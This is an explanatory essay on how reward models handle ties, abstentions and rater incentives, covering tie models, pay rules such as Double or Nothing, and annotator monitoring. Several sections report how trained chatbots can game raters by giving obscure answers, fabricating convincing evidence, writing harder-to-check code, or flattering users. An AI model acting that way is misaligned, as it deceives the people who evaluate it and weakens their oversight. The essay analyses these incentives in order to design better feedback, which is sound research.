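Many reward models learn from paired comparisons, using the same Bradley-Terry model that ranks systems on leaderboards. The probability that a rater prefers the first response is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the reward model's scores for the two responses. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this method needs no absolute labels because the reward model only has to rank the responses in each pair correctly.

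A simple way to include ties is to count each one as half a win for both responses. *RSI Arena* (2026) does this when it ranks models, and it counts "both are bad" the same way. That is reasonable for a ranking, but a reward model trained this way would not learn that both responses were unacceptable. A developer could instead record "both are bad" as a disapproval of each response.

Rao and Kupper published a fuller treatment of ties in 1967. Let w₁ and w₂ be the strengths of the two responses, equal to e raised to the power of their scores. A parameter θ of at least 1 controls how readily raters call a tie:

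- First response wins: w₁/(w₁ + θw₂)
- Second response wins: w₂/(w₂ + θw₁)
- Tie: (θ² − 1)w₁w₂/[(w₁ + θw₂)(θw₁ + w₂)]

When θ is 1, ties never happen and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. When the responses are equally strong, raters call a tie one third of the time if θ is 2 and two thirds of the time if θ is 5. The formula is an ordered logit applied to the difference between the scores, with cut-points at −log θ and log θ, so it suits ties that mean "about equally good" but not ties that mean "I can't compare these".

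*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) interprets the threshold as the smallest difference a judge can notice, so ties become more likely as the scores get closer. This is compatible with Tang and colleagues' finding that ties on Arena are about equally common whether the two models are close or far apart in ability, because the training formula compares two answers, not the models' general ability.

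Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) show in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* that a standard reward model underestimates how strongly people prefer the better response if raters have to choose a winner and pick at random when they see a tie. If the tie parameter θ is 5 and the true difference in scores is 1, the reward model learns a difference of about 0.58. It still ranks the better response first, but the size of the difference matters because training balances the reward against a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

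The experiments support modelling ties, but they were small. Most used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues first corrected the estimated bias in an Anthropic dataset that contains no ties. With the correction, a very small model's accuracy at predicting the preferred response rose from 53% to 60%. They then trained a larger model with and without the correction, and two AI judges compared the responses. Excluding ties, one judge preferred the corrected model's responses 56% of the time and the other 54%.

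They then had two language models look for ties in the same dataset of more than 160,000 comparisons. Llama 3 found 847 and Qwen2 found 3,553. The tie formula helped more with a larger share of tied pairs in the training data, but the benefit was less consistent when Qwen2 labeled the ties.

No human labelled any of these ties. Liu and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work and attribute it to the scarcity of such data and the cost of collecting it. In the more recent votes that *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studies, people marked 18.7% as ties and another 17.0% as "both are bad". The paper uses these votes to measure how people's standards change, but votes like these would test the tie formula better than labels from a language model.

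Human ties would also help test the assumption that raters choose at random when forced to pick. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) argues that people often answer without having a real opinion. In two datasets of human ratings used for RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the paper found that inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions instead of cancelling out. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. If forced choices between tied responses lean towards the longer one, for instance, the reward model will learn to prefer length, and the correction for random choices won't remove that preference.

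Developers' usual tests may not detect the damage that forced answers cause. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) deliberately corrupted labels used to train several reward models. The reward signal halved once between one sixth and one third of the labels were wrong, but pairwise accuracy, the standard measure, hardly changed. A developer comparing a dataset with ties to one without them should therefore check the size of the reward differences as well as the accuracy.

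### Two early designs

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), one of the works that established RLHF, already separated a tie from an inability to judge. The researchers trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents using judgments from contractors, who watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The software recorded a tie as an even split, which pulls the predicted rewards of the two clips together. It left "can't tell" answers out of the database.

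Leaving out "can't tell" answers can cause a problem, as the instructions for one robot task show. The robot had to balance a pendulum, which sometimes swung off the side of the screen. If raters had answered "can't tell" whenever this happened, the reward model would have learned nothing directly about off-screen behaviour. Christiano and colleagues told raters to expect to give this answer often, but to prefer a clip in which the pendulum was visible and hadn't fallen to one in which they couldn't see it.

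The Atari instructions discouraged abstention more directly. Contractors were told to avoid "can't tell" unless they were truly confused, and to play the game for five minutes before they started. A short lesson like this can turn some abstentions into informed verdicts, though it works better for a simple game like Pong than for a technical subject like pharmacology.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, OpenAI researchers (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) had people individually label each step of AI-written solutions to mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral. They released the results as PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 labels after filtering.

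The paper defines "neutral" in two ways. In the main text, the label indicates ambiguity and applies to steps that are subtly misleading, or valid but poor suggestions. In the summary of the labelling instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, but doesn't make progress towards the solution. A misleading step fits only the first definition well. Neither definition covers cases where the labeller can't follow the mathematics. Lightman and colleagues discarded labels from people who couldn't complete the task, so a neutral label in PRM800K is closer to a neutral rating than to an abstention.

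"Let's Verify Step by Step" trained a reward model to predict a probability for each of the three labels, so neutral steps could be counted as either positive or negative afterwards. To compare the two options, the paper used the reward model to choose the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. When the step scores were multiplied, the chosen solutions were right 78.2% of the time with neutral counted as positive and 77.4% with neutral counted as negative, a difference of four problems. When each solution was scored by its lowest-scoring step instead, counting neutral as negative did slightly better, at 77.8% against 77.6%.

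The choice mattered little for picking among finished solutions. It could matter more in training, because a system can learn to produce more of whatever earns a neutral label. Lightman and colleagues did not attempt such training with this reward model, but the result might resemble an early phase of their data collection, when solutions could continue from a neutral step if no positive one was available. Those solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made very slow progress.

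### Why being hard to judge can pay

Suppose a chatbot doesn't know the correct answer to a question and can give either a clear wrong answer or an obscure one. Raters can easily see that the clear answer is wrong, so 10% approve, 10% are unsure and 80% disapprove. The obscure answer is full of technical terms, and 10% approve, 70% are unsure and 20% disapprove. The table also includes a correct answer on a hard subject, with 25% approving, 70% unsure and 5% disapproving. Each score is approvals minus disapprovals, plus whatever value the developer gives to unsure ratings.

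| Treatment of unsure raters | Clear wrong answer | Obscure wrong answer | Correct answer, hard subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain, counted as 0 | −0.70 | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| Abstain, dropped from the average | −0.78 | −0.33 | +0.67 |
| Forced to choose, 80% approve | −0.64 | +0.32 | +0.62 |
| Abstain, counted as −0.5 | −0.75 | −0.45 | −0.15 |
| Abstain, counted as −1 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.50 |
| An expert decides instead | −0.80 | −0.80 | +0.90 |

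If abstentions count as zero, the chatbot scores 0.6 higher by being obscure. It can learn to do this without intending to, because training makes higher-scoring responses more likely, and obscure responses will score higher on questions it can't answer correctly. A clear, correct answer would still score highest, so the incentive to be obscure is strongest on questions at the limits of the chatbot's ability, which are also the hardest for raters to judge.

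A binary scale can make this worse. If 80% of unsure raters approve when forced to choose, the obscure answer gets a positive score even though it is wrong. If they split evenly, forcing a choice is equivalent on average to counting abstentions as zero, and if only a quarter approve, it is equivalent to counting them as −0.5. Telling raters to disapprove of anything they haven't been able to verify would keep the binary scale but remove the reward for obscurity, since it corresponds to −1 in the table.

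That instruction also penalises honest answers on hard subjects. Suppose the chatbot could give a vague reply that raters find easy to judge, and half approve and half disapprove, so it scores 0. The correct technical answer scores higher than the vague one if abstentions count as 0, but lower if they count as −0.5 or −1. A medical chatbot trained this way might learn to avoid discussing drug interactions and talk about seeing a doctor instead.

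A possible compromise is to penalise a reply only for abstentions above the usual rate for its question. If raters normally abstain on 10% of replies to a question, the obscure answer's abstention rate is 60 percentage points too high. Subtracting 0.6 lowers its score to −0.7, the same as the clear wrong answer. If raters normally abstain on 70% of replies about a hard subject, the correct answer keeps its score of 0.20. The developer should measure the usual rate on a fixed set of reference answers. Otherwise the rate would rise as the chatbot became more obscure, and the penalty would shrink. This adjustment does not help catch wrong answers to questions where most raters can't judge even the clearest reply.

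The method in the last row of the table avoids both problems by replacing abstentions with an expert's verdicts. It is the most expensive option, but the expert needn't judge every abstention. If she judges a random tenth of them and each verdict counts ten times, the scores are the same on average but vary more. The sample must be random, because a system could otherwise learn to write obscure replies in areas that experts never check.

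### Evidence that training can make wrong answers more convincing

A system can get approval for a wrong answer by being obscure, but it may do better by sounding right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect by having people judge a model's outputs before and after training.

In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. The table shows the share of wrong outputs that people approved, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

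| Task and source of the training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, human judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Question answering, preferences from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, the two simplest tests for each problem | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People's overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The trained model fabricated more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its incorrect programs were harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer separate functions, so the students had to rely on simple tests, which the programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for being correct, it misled people far less often.

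The evaluators stated their confidence that an output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The 50% answer was a kind of middle option, but it counted as disapproval. In the programming task, choosing 75% never paid less than choosing 50%, and Wen and colleagues say they deliberately discouraged unsure answers. The study therefore can't show how many people would have abstained if they had no reason to avoid it. It suggests a limit to what abstention could achieve, because after the model was trained on the question-answering task, more evaluators approved of wrong answers with 100% confidence.

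In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenge these results. They reviewed the code and report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. The human judgements in the original study still show that a badly trained model can fool careful readers, but the study's figures don't reliably indicate how much ordinary training would increase the problem.

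*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later provided some separate evidence. It reports that, in shopping scenarios, RLHF raised the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80% and increased all four kinds of misleading language that the paper measures. On political questions, weasel words rose by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. Such vague wording gives a rater fewer definite claims to check.

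*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. An abstain button offers little protection against flattery, because a user who enjoys a reply has no doubt about how to rate it.

Asking people again after they have seen the consequences may help more. *RLHS* (2025) describes a study in which 200 participants used AI models for help with shopping decisions. Satisfaction with the model trained on immediate feedback fell sharply once people learned how their choices had turned out. The paper proposes training on feedback given after people see simulated outcomes. A rating project could apply the same idea to abstentions. If a rater abstains on a reply about a software fault, for example, the project could set the reply aside and ask for her verdict after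 she has tried the suggested fix.

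## Paying raters so that they abstain when they should

A rater who knows when to abstain may still answer if abstaining costs her money. Ordinary pay schemes tend to reward her for abstaining on everything or on nothing. A better scheme has to pay more for an abstention than for a wrong answer, but less than for a right one.

### How ordinary pay distorts the scale

Suppose a project pays $2 per reply, whether the rater gives a verdict or abstains. A rater who spends six minutes on each careful verdict earns $20 an hour. Abstaining without reading takes perhaps 15 seconds, so a rater who does that every time earns about $480 an hour. Ding and Zhou warn that workers who earn the same for "unsure" as for a label may choose "unsure" every time.

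A binary scale doesn't remove the temptation to skip the work, because a rater can approve every reply without reading it. But some of those replies may be gold questions, which she could get wrong. Abstaining is safer for her because an abstention can't be wrong. It also does less damage to the data than a careless approval, because it leaves a gap instead of an error.

Paying nothing for abstentions causes the opposite problem. A rater who has spent six minutes on a reply about drug interactions and still can't decide loses $2 by saying so. Shah and Zhou point out that crowdsourcing projects typically pay workers in proportion to the amount they complete, which leads them to answer questions they are unsure of. Withholding pay for wrong answers isn't enough to stop this, because a coin flip still earns $1 on average and an abstention earns nothing.

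If a project pays $1 for a correct verdict, nothing for a wrong one and *s* dollars for an abstention, a rater who wants to earn the most gives a verdict whenever her chance of being right is above *s*. She never abstains if *s* is 0 and always abstains if *s* is 1. To make her abstain below 75% confidence, the project should pay 75 cents for an abstention.

The threat of dismissal can distort ratings even when the pay gives raters the right incentives. Suppose a vendor drops raters who agree with the majority less than 80% of the time. A rater who agrees with the majority on 98% of easy replies and 60% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each, scores 79% and loses her job. If abstentions are left out of the score, she can raise it to 98% by abstaining on every hard reply, including those on which she would have been right and the majority wrong. If abstentions count as disagreements, her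 safest course is to guess the majority's verdict instead of abstaining.

### The Double or Nothing rule

Shah and Zhou designed a pay rule for projects that can mix gold questions into the work. The designer chooses a confidence threshold T, as discussed earlier, and a maximum payment. Raters know how many gold questions there are but not which ones they are. After a rater finishes the batch, the project works out her pay in three steps:

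1. Start with the maximum payment multiplied by T once for each gold question.
2. Multiply by 1/T for each gold question she answered correctly, and by 1 for each one she skipped.
3. Multiply by 0 if she answered any gold question wrongly.

With T = 0.75, three gold questions and a maximum of $1, the starting amount is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42 cents. Each correct answer raises it by a third.

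| Result on the three gold questions | Pay |
|---|---|
| Three correct | $1.00 |
| Two correct, one skipped | $0.75 |
| One correct, two skipped | $0.56 |
| All skipped | $0.42 |
| Any wrong answer | $0 |

This encourages honest abstention. Suppose a rater has answered two of the gold questions and is sure both answers are right. If she skips the third, she gets 75 cents. If she answers it, she gets $1 if she is right and nothing if she is wrong, so her expected pay is 60 cents at 60% confidence and 90 cents at 90%. In general, answering instead of skipping multiplies her expected pay by p/T, where p is her confidence in the answer, so it raises her expected pay only when p is above T. Since any item could be a gold question, she should apply the same test to every item.

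With a threshold of one half, the rule becomes the double-or-nothing bet it is named after. Shah and Zhou's sample instructions for workers describe a reward that starts at 10 cents, doubles with each correct answer to a gold question and falls to zero after a wrong one.

The rule uses one threshold for every answer, but the medical chatbot needed two credence cut-offs, 0.875 for approving and 0.5 for disapproving. A project could adapt the rule by multiplying pay by 1/0.875, or about 1.14, for each correct approval and by 1/0.5, or 2, for each correct disapproval. A rater would then expect to earn the most by approving when their credence is above 0.875, disapproving when it is below 0.5, and abstaining in between. The largest possible payment would depend on how many gold replies were bad, so the designer would have to account for that number when setting the starting amount.

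### Why the rule has to be so harsh

Shah and Zhou proved that the seemingly severe penalty of losing everything for one mistake follows from a much milder requirement, which they call the no-free-lunch condition. Under this condition, a worker who answers one or more gold questions and gets them all wrong receives the minimum payment. Double or Nothing is the only rule that meets this condition and is also incentive-compatible, meaning that a worker maximises her expected pay by answering when her confidence is above the threshold and skipping when it is below.

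The proof starts with a worker whose confidence on one gold question is exactly 75%. She must expect the same pay from answering and skipping, or the threshold would be somewhere else. Whatever happens on the other gold questions, therefore:

0.75 × (pay if right) + 0.25 × (pay if wrong) = pay if skipped

If a worker gets one gold question wrong and skips the other two, the no-free-lunch condition sets her pay at the minimum, which here is zero. If she had answered the second question instead of skipping it, the equation would require her pay if right and her pay if wrong to average out to zero. Since pay can't be negative, both must be zero. The same argument applies to the third question, so one wrong answer reduces her pay to zero however well she does on the rest. For a worker with no wrong answers, the equation reduces to 0.75 × (pay if right) = pay if skipped, so a correct answer must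 multiply her pay by 1/0.75.

A gentler rule that adds up rewards is also incentive-compatible, but it breaks the no-free-lunch condition. With three gold questions, it would pay 33 cents for each correct answer, 25 cents for each skip and nothing for a wrong answer, so someone with one wrong answer and two skips would still earn 50 cents. The next table gives the average pay under both rules for three workers facing yes-or-no questions.

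| Worker | Double or Nothing | Adding up rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin on everything | $0.13 | $0.50 |
| Skips everything | $0.42 | $0.75 |
| Answers everything, right 90% of the time | $0.73 | $0.90 |

Under the additive rule, a worker who never reads a question earns five-sixths as much as one who is right 90% of the time. Shah and Zhou proved that, for a given maximum payment, no incentive-compatible rule pays less than theirs to someone who skips every question or answers at random.

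Shah and Zhou also proved that no incentive-compatible rule can give the minimum payment to a worker who skips everything, so a designer who objects to paying 42 cents for no work can't cut that payment to the minimum. If the rule did pay the minimum, a worker who was unsure about every question would have nothing to lose by guessing at one, so she would guess. Restricting the rule to workers who are confident about at least one answer doesn't solve the problem, because the gold questions may all be ones that such a worker would skip. The only exception is when every question is a gold question, which means that all the answers are already known.

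### The Mechanical Turk experiments

Shah and Zhou tested the rule in 2013 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The nine tasks included recognising the Golden Gate Bridge, naming dog breeds, copying out licence plates and transcribing speech. Each task had three versions. In the ordinary version, workers had to answer everything and earned a fixed bonus for each gold question they answered correctly. The second version added an "I'm not sure" option and the Double or Nothing rule, and the third also asked workers how confident they were. Thirty-five workers completed each version of each task, for a total of 945 completed worker-tasks.

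In the bridge task, workers received 3 cents for taking part, plus a bonus that depended on three gold questions. In the ordinary version, they earned 5 cents for each correct gold answer. With the skip option, the bonus started at 5.9 cents and grew by half with each correct gold answer, up to about 20 cents. The instructions required workers to mark something for every photograph, so the researchers could tell an abstention from a blank.

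In the version with confidence levels, a correct answer marked "absolutely sure" raised the bonus by 50%, and a wrong one still wiped it out. A correct answer marked "moderately sure" raised the bonus by 40%, and a wrong one halved it. Under these terms, a worker should skip below about 56% confidence, choose "moderately sure" up to about 83%, and choose "absolutely sure" above that. Honest mistakes therefore cost workers less, and the project also collects answers from workers who are only fairly confident.

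When workers could skip questions, they made far fewer errors on the ones they attempted, and the total cost was similar or lower in most tasks. Shah and Zhou also tested whether the missing answers cancelled out this gain. In the five multiple-choice tasks, they repeatedly drew groups of 3 to 11 workers and combined each group's answers by majority vote. In most cases the groups that could skip made fewer errors, and in many cases the error rate fell by half or more.

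The experiments can't show how much of this improvement came from the pay rule, because workers in the ordinary version had neither the skip option nor the new rule, and nobody had the option with ordinary pay. An "I'm not sure" button may have produced most of the improvement by itself. Only the bridge task used a yes-or-no question, which is the format of an approve-or-disapprove rating. The confidence thresholds ranged from one third to two thirds, so no task tested one as high as 0.75.

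Shah and Zhou treat the results as preliminary for other reasons. The workers spent little time under the payment rule and earned small sums, so they probably didn't work out the best strategy, and moderately different payments might have produced much the same behaviour. Shah and Zhou think incentive compatibility matters more over the long run, when workers and bloggers have had time to look for ways to game a scheme. Their peer-reviewed version, published in 2016, still calls the experiments preliminary.

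### The cost of effort

Double or Nothing encourages workers to report their confidence honestly, but it doesn't account for the effort they need to become confident. This matters little when workers label photographs of bridges, but more when they rate long AI answers, because they can abstain to avoid the reading.

Suppose a batch contains 30 replies that take ten minutes each, and the rater values her time at $18 an hour, so reading the whole batch costs her $90. She is right about 95% of the replies she reads. With three gold questions and a threshold of 0.75, the maximum payment has to be about $207 before she gains by reading everything. She then earns $177 on average for $90 worth of work. Her pay has to be that high because she could earn $87 by skipping everything.

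Adding gold questions makes skipping everything less profitable. With ten in the batch, a maximum payment of about $166 is enough. A rater who reads everything earns $99 on average, and one who skips everything gets about $9. But the project has to pay experts to establish the correct answers for ten of the 30 replies. The careful rater also has a 40% chance of making at least one mistake on the gold questions and earning nothing for five hours of work.

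### Aversion to risk

Most people would prefer a guaranteed $99 to a 60% chance of $166. A rater who dislikes risk will abstain too often under Double or Nothing, because skipping protects what she has already earned.

Economists describe this preference with a utility function, which converts money into how much a person values it. Suppose a rater's utility is the square root of her pay, so that $4 is worth only twice as much to her as $1. A correct answer multiplies her pay by 1/0.75 but her utility by only 1/√0.75, so answering is worthwhile only if her confidence is above √0.75, or about 87%. The designer wanted her to answer whenever her confidence was above 75%, and may mistake her caution for a lack of knowledge.

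Shah and Zhou show how to correct for this if the designer knows the rater's utility function. The designer calculates the reward in units of utility and then converts it into money. For the square-root rater, this means squaring each dollar amount in the earlier table of payments. Three correct answers still earn $1, but two correct answers and one skip earn 56 cents instead of 75, and skipping everything earns 18 cents instead of 42. The lower pay for skipping exactly offsets her caution, so she again answers when she is at least 75% confident. However, raters differ in how much they dislike risk, and a correction that suits a cautious rater would make a bolder one guess when she should skip.

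Shah and Zhou don't think the correction is necessary on sites like Mechanical Turk, where a worker may do a hundred tasks in a day for a few tens of cents each, so good and bad luck soon even out. This argument is persuasive for short tasks but not for specialists who spend five hours on a batch. A project with specialists could divide the work into smaller batches with separate bonuses, guarantee most of their pay, or use the additive rule and accept that it pays more to people who skip.

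### Paying for agreement with other raters

Gold questions need known answers. A pharmacist can establish whether a reply gives a safe dose, but no expert can say for certain whether a letter of condolence has the right tone. When the answer isn't known, the usual substitute is to compare raters with one another.

Ding and Zhou propose a simple payment rule for the three-way scale. A rater earns 1 unit for a label that matches the combined label from all the raters, nothing for one that doesn't, and T for choosing "unsure". They reason that a rater whose confidence is above T expects to earn more by answering. Their reasoning is exactly right only if the combined label is always correct.

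If the majority is sometimes wrong, raters need to be more confident than T before answering pays. Suppose the majority of the other raters is right with probability *q*, and its errors are independent of this rater's. Her verdict matches theirs if both are right or both are wrong, which has the probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). With T = 0.75, she should then answer only above these levels of confidence:

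| Chance that the majority is right | Confidence at which answering pays |
|---|---|
| 100% | 75% |
| 95% | 78% |
| 80% | 92% |
| 75% | 100% |

A designer with an estimate of *q* can correct this by paying less for abstentions. If the majority is right 80% of the time, an abstention should earn 0.65 instead of 0.75, and raters will again answer only when they are at least 75% confident.

No such correction works when raters share an error. Suppose a pharmacist rates the ibuprofen reply alongside lay raters. She is 90% sure that the reply is unacceptable because it doesn't ask about diuretics. She also knows that lay raters find it convincing, and she thinks there is a 95% chance that most of them will approve it. She expects to earn 0.05 if she disapproves, 0.75 if she abstains and 0.95 if she approves. The project therefore pays her most for approving a reply that she thinks is unacceptable,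 even though it hired her to catch such mistakes.

Raters can also agree without reading anything. If everyone else approves every reply, a rater earns the most by doing the same, and the data will show perfect agreement. Raters can fall into this habit without conspiring, for example if they notice that most replies in a project are good and that approving is usually safe. Mixing in even a few gold questions with bad replies makes this strategy costly.

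Paying raters for agreement works best on questions where they notice different things and make different mistakes, such as whether a summary leaves out an important point. It works worst on fluent falsehoods, which are among the outputs where a developer most needs raters in the minority to answer honestly.

### Monitoring and paying preference annotators

The problem of missing answers is greatest in paired comparisons of style or helpfulness, where two careful people can legitimately prefer different responses. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how a company could monitor and pay the annotators who make these comparisons. Judging annotators by the finished model's performance is impractical, because the company trains the model on data from many people at once and sees the result much later.

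Liu and colleagues assume that an annotator judges a certain share of comparisons carefully and flips a coin on the rest. To estimate that share, the company usually has an expert judge some of the same comparisons and counts how often the two agree, but agreement is a weak measure of care when preferences are nearly even. Suppose that, for each pair, 60% of careful people would prefer the first response, and the expert also has a 60% chance of preferring it. A careful annotator will agree with the expert 52% of the time, and someone who always flips a coin will agree 50% of the time. If both 60% figures were 95% instead, the agreement rates would be about 90% and 50%.

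Liu and colleagues used four public preference datasets to calculate how many checks a company would need. On three of them, even the best possible test would need about 100 to 500 checked comparisons per annotator to keep errors reasonably low. An annotator might produce 1,000 comparisons a week, so weekly checks would take up a large share of an expert's time. Liu and colleagues note that a company that could afford this could hire the experts to do the annotation instead. The fourth dataset needed far fewer checks because most of its pairs had a clear winner.

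They suggest showing annotators some of the same comparisons twice and counting how often they repeat their answers. If careful annotators change their minds on 1% of repeats, someone who is always careful will be consistent on 99%, and someone who is careful on only 80% of comparisons will be consistent on about 89%. Over 50 repeats, the first would have roughly 49 or 50 matches and the second about 45, a large enough difference to notice. The method requires no expert, and legitimate differences between people don't affect it.

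The result depends on careful annotators rarely changing their minds. That may not hold when two responses are nearly equal, as Ghafouri and colleagues' evidence that people often answer without a real opinion suggests. A tie option could help by giving careful annotators a stable answer.

Consistency is also easy to fake. An annotator who always picks the response on the left will repeat every answer unless the software swaps the two responses. One who approves everything, or who abstains on everything on a three-way scale, will be perfectly consistent. Repeats also don't expose a lay rater who sincerely believes a fluent falsehood. Liu and colleagues' model leaves out these cases because it has only two labels and treats all carelessness as coin flipping. Repeats are therefore better at detecting fatigue and random clicking than at detecting shortcuts.

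### Bonuses and pay in proportion to quality

Liu and colleagues compare two common ways for a company to base pay on measured quality. Under a bonus scheme, an annotator receives a fixed extra sum if she passes enough checks, such as 45 out of 50. Under linear pay, she earns the same amount for each check she passes.

Under the bonus scheme, an annotator who expects to pass about 45 checks has a strong reason to be careful, because one more match may decide whether she gets the bonus. Someone who expects to pass 49 can relax a little, and someone who expects to pass 35 may give up. Linear pay gives all three the same reward for an additional match.

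Liu and colleagues measured each scheme against an ideal in which the company can observe quality directly. Real schemes fall short because checks involve luck, and risk-averse annotators want compensation for it. In the researchers' model, the shortfall under linear pay shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checks, and no other scheme can shrink it at a faster rate. Under a bonus, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Quadrupling the number of checks cuts the shortfall to a quarter with linear pay but only to a little under half with a bonus.

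Their model also includes effort. They assume that each further improvement in quality takes at least as much extra effort as the one before, so going from 95% to 96% careful work takes at least as much as going from 80% to 81%. A company should therefore stop short of perfect care, at the level where a further improvement is worth no more than it costs.

If annotators don't mind risk, linear pay reaches the ideal with any number of checks, even a few noisy ones, as long as the company makes the reward per match large enough. Extra monitoring is therefore valuable in this model only because annotators are risk-averse.

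These conclusions come from mathematics and simulations based on real preference data, not from a trial with paid annotators, and the model has no option to abstain. Still, it suggests caution about using Double or Nothing for long tasks, because that rule resembles an extreme bonus scheme in which a rater loses the whole bonus for one mistake on a gold question. The additive version, which pays 33 cents for a correct answer and 25 cents for a skip, is close to linear pay. It exposes raters to less risk, but it also pays 75 cents to a rater who skips everything.

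### A pay scheme for mixed judgements

Many projects ask for both factual and subjective judgements, and they can pay for each differently. For the ibuprofen reply, a project might ask one question about medical accuracy and another about tone. It could pay raters by the hour, so that abstaining doesn't affect their basic wage, and add bonuses for quality.

The accuracy bonus could depend on gold replies that a pharmacist has checked, using Double or Nothing for short tasks and the additive rule for long ones. The tone bonus could be proportional to how many repeated items the rater answers consistently. Items she abstains on both times should earn no bonus, since otherwise she could collect all of it by abstaining on everything.

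The project could discourage lazy abstentions without penalising honest ones by having the pharmacist check a small random sample of abstentions. If a rater said she lacked the knowledge to judge a reply, but she only had to check whether the chatbot answered in the right language, she probably didn't read it. When a rater disagrees with her colleagues, the project should send the reply to the pharmacist and decide whom to dismiss only after seeing who was right.

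## Raters who want a particular result

Bonuses can steer a rater who mainly wants to be paid, but some raters also want a particular output, model or policy to win. An employee of an AI company might vote on a public leaderboard that ranks her firm's model. A campaigner might rate chatbot answers about abortion, knowing that the ratings will decide which answers the developer allows. When the software simply adds up the ratings, such a rater usually has no reason to choose a middle option.

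### Why a stake pushes ratings to the ends of the scale

Suppose an output passes if its net approval is above zero, and let T be the total from all the other raters. One more rater has three choices:

- If she approves, the output passes when T is at least 0.
- If she abstains, it passes when T is at least 1.
- If she disapproves, it passes when T is at least 2.

If a rater wants the output to pass, approving is never worse than abstaining, and it is better when T is 0. Abstaining is better than disapproving when T is 1. If she wants the output to fail, the order reverses and disapproving is her best choice. In both cases, her best choice doesn't depend on what she thinks of the output's quality.

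With many raters, the chances that T is 0 and that T is 1 are almost equal. If d is this chance and v is what she would pay to see the output pass, a rating of s has an expected benefit of roughly s × d × v. If d is 1% and v is $50, approving is worth 50 cents to her, abstaining is worth nothing and disapproving costs her 50 cents. The benefit changes linearly with s, so it is largest at one end of the scale unless v is zero. A slider from −100 to +100 would have the same problem. Someone with a stake of $1 should also give the same rating as someone with a stake of $1 million.

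A rater who wants one of several outputs to win may be unsure how to rate her second choice. Suppose she values a win for X at 10, a win for Y at 6 and a win for Z at 0. A point for Y helps her if Y is tied with Z, but hurts her if Y is tied with X. Its expected value is 6 times the chance of a tie between Y and Z, minus 4 times the chance of a tie between X and Y. If the two ties are equally likely, she should approve Y. If a tie between X and Y is twice as likely as one between Y and Z, she should disapprove. Abstaining is never better than both verdicts, and it equals them only when a tie between X and Y is exactly one and a half times as likely as one between Y and Z.

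In *Preference intensity representation*, Nuñez and Laslier (2014) proved a general version of this result for large elections. In an equilibrium, no voter can do better by changing only their own ballot. For every equilibrium in which some voters use middle grades, there is another with the same scores in which everyone uses only the extremes. A ballot that approves X, abstains on Y and disapproves Z is the average of two ballots that differ only in approving or disapproving Y, so a strategic voter would cast it only if those two were equally good for her. Nuñez and Laslier conclude that any scale with a fixed number of grades is strategically equivalent to approval voting.

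The proof assumes that one ballot can't noticeably change which ties are likely, but in a small group it can. Nuñez and Laslier give an example with seven voters, three candidates and grades of 0, 1 and 2. Two voters value their favourite at 6, their second choice at 1 and their last choice at 0, and they don't know how another voter will grade their favourite. Their expected value is about 1.11 if they give their second choice the middle grade, and 1 if they give it either extreme grade. Strategic abstentions may therefore occur when a small panel compares several outputs, but they shouldn't occur when a panel judges one output against a fixed bar, because the argument about T holds for any number of raters.

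### How many people exaggerate

Real voters exaggerate much less than the theory predicts. *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon, 2020) reports evidence of this from an experiment held alongside the first round of the 2017 French presidential election. People who had just cast their official vote could grade all 11 candidates on an experimental ballot. In Hérouville, 661 people took part, each using either a four-grade scale (0 to 3) or a six-grade scale (0 to 5).

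| | Four grades | Six grades |
|---|---|---|
| Used only the extreme grades, all candidates | 11.7% | 4.5% |
| Used only the extreme grades, five major candidates | 18% | 8.7% |
| Used both the top and the bottom grade at least once | 83.5% | 65.0% |

On the six-grade scale, about a third of the voters didn't use the full range, nearly always because they gave nobody the top grade. This reduced their influence. A voter who gives her favourite a 3 and her least favourite a 0 moves the gap between them by three points, when she could have moved it by five. Baujard and colleagues think such voters were describing their opinions instead of trying to affect the result, much as a teacher may decide that no essay deserves full marks.

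Even the few ballots with only extreme grades may have been sincere. On the four-grade scale, 7% of the people who did not approve of Marine Le Pen gave her a middle grade, compared with 33% to 40% for the three more widely liked major candidates. People who reject a candidate completely will give the lowest grade whether or not they are being strategic.

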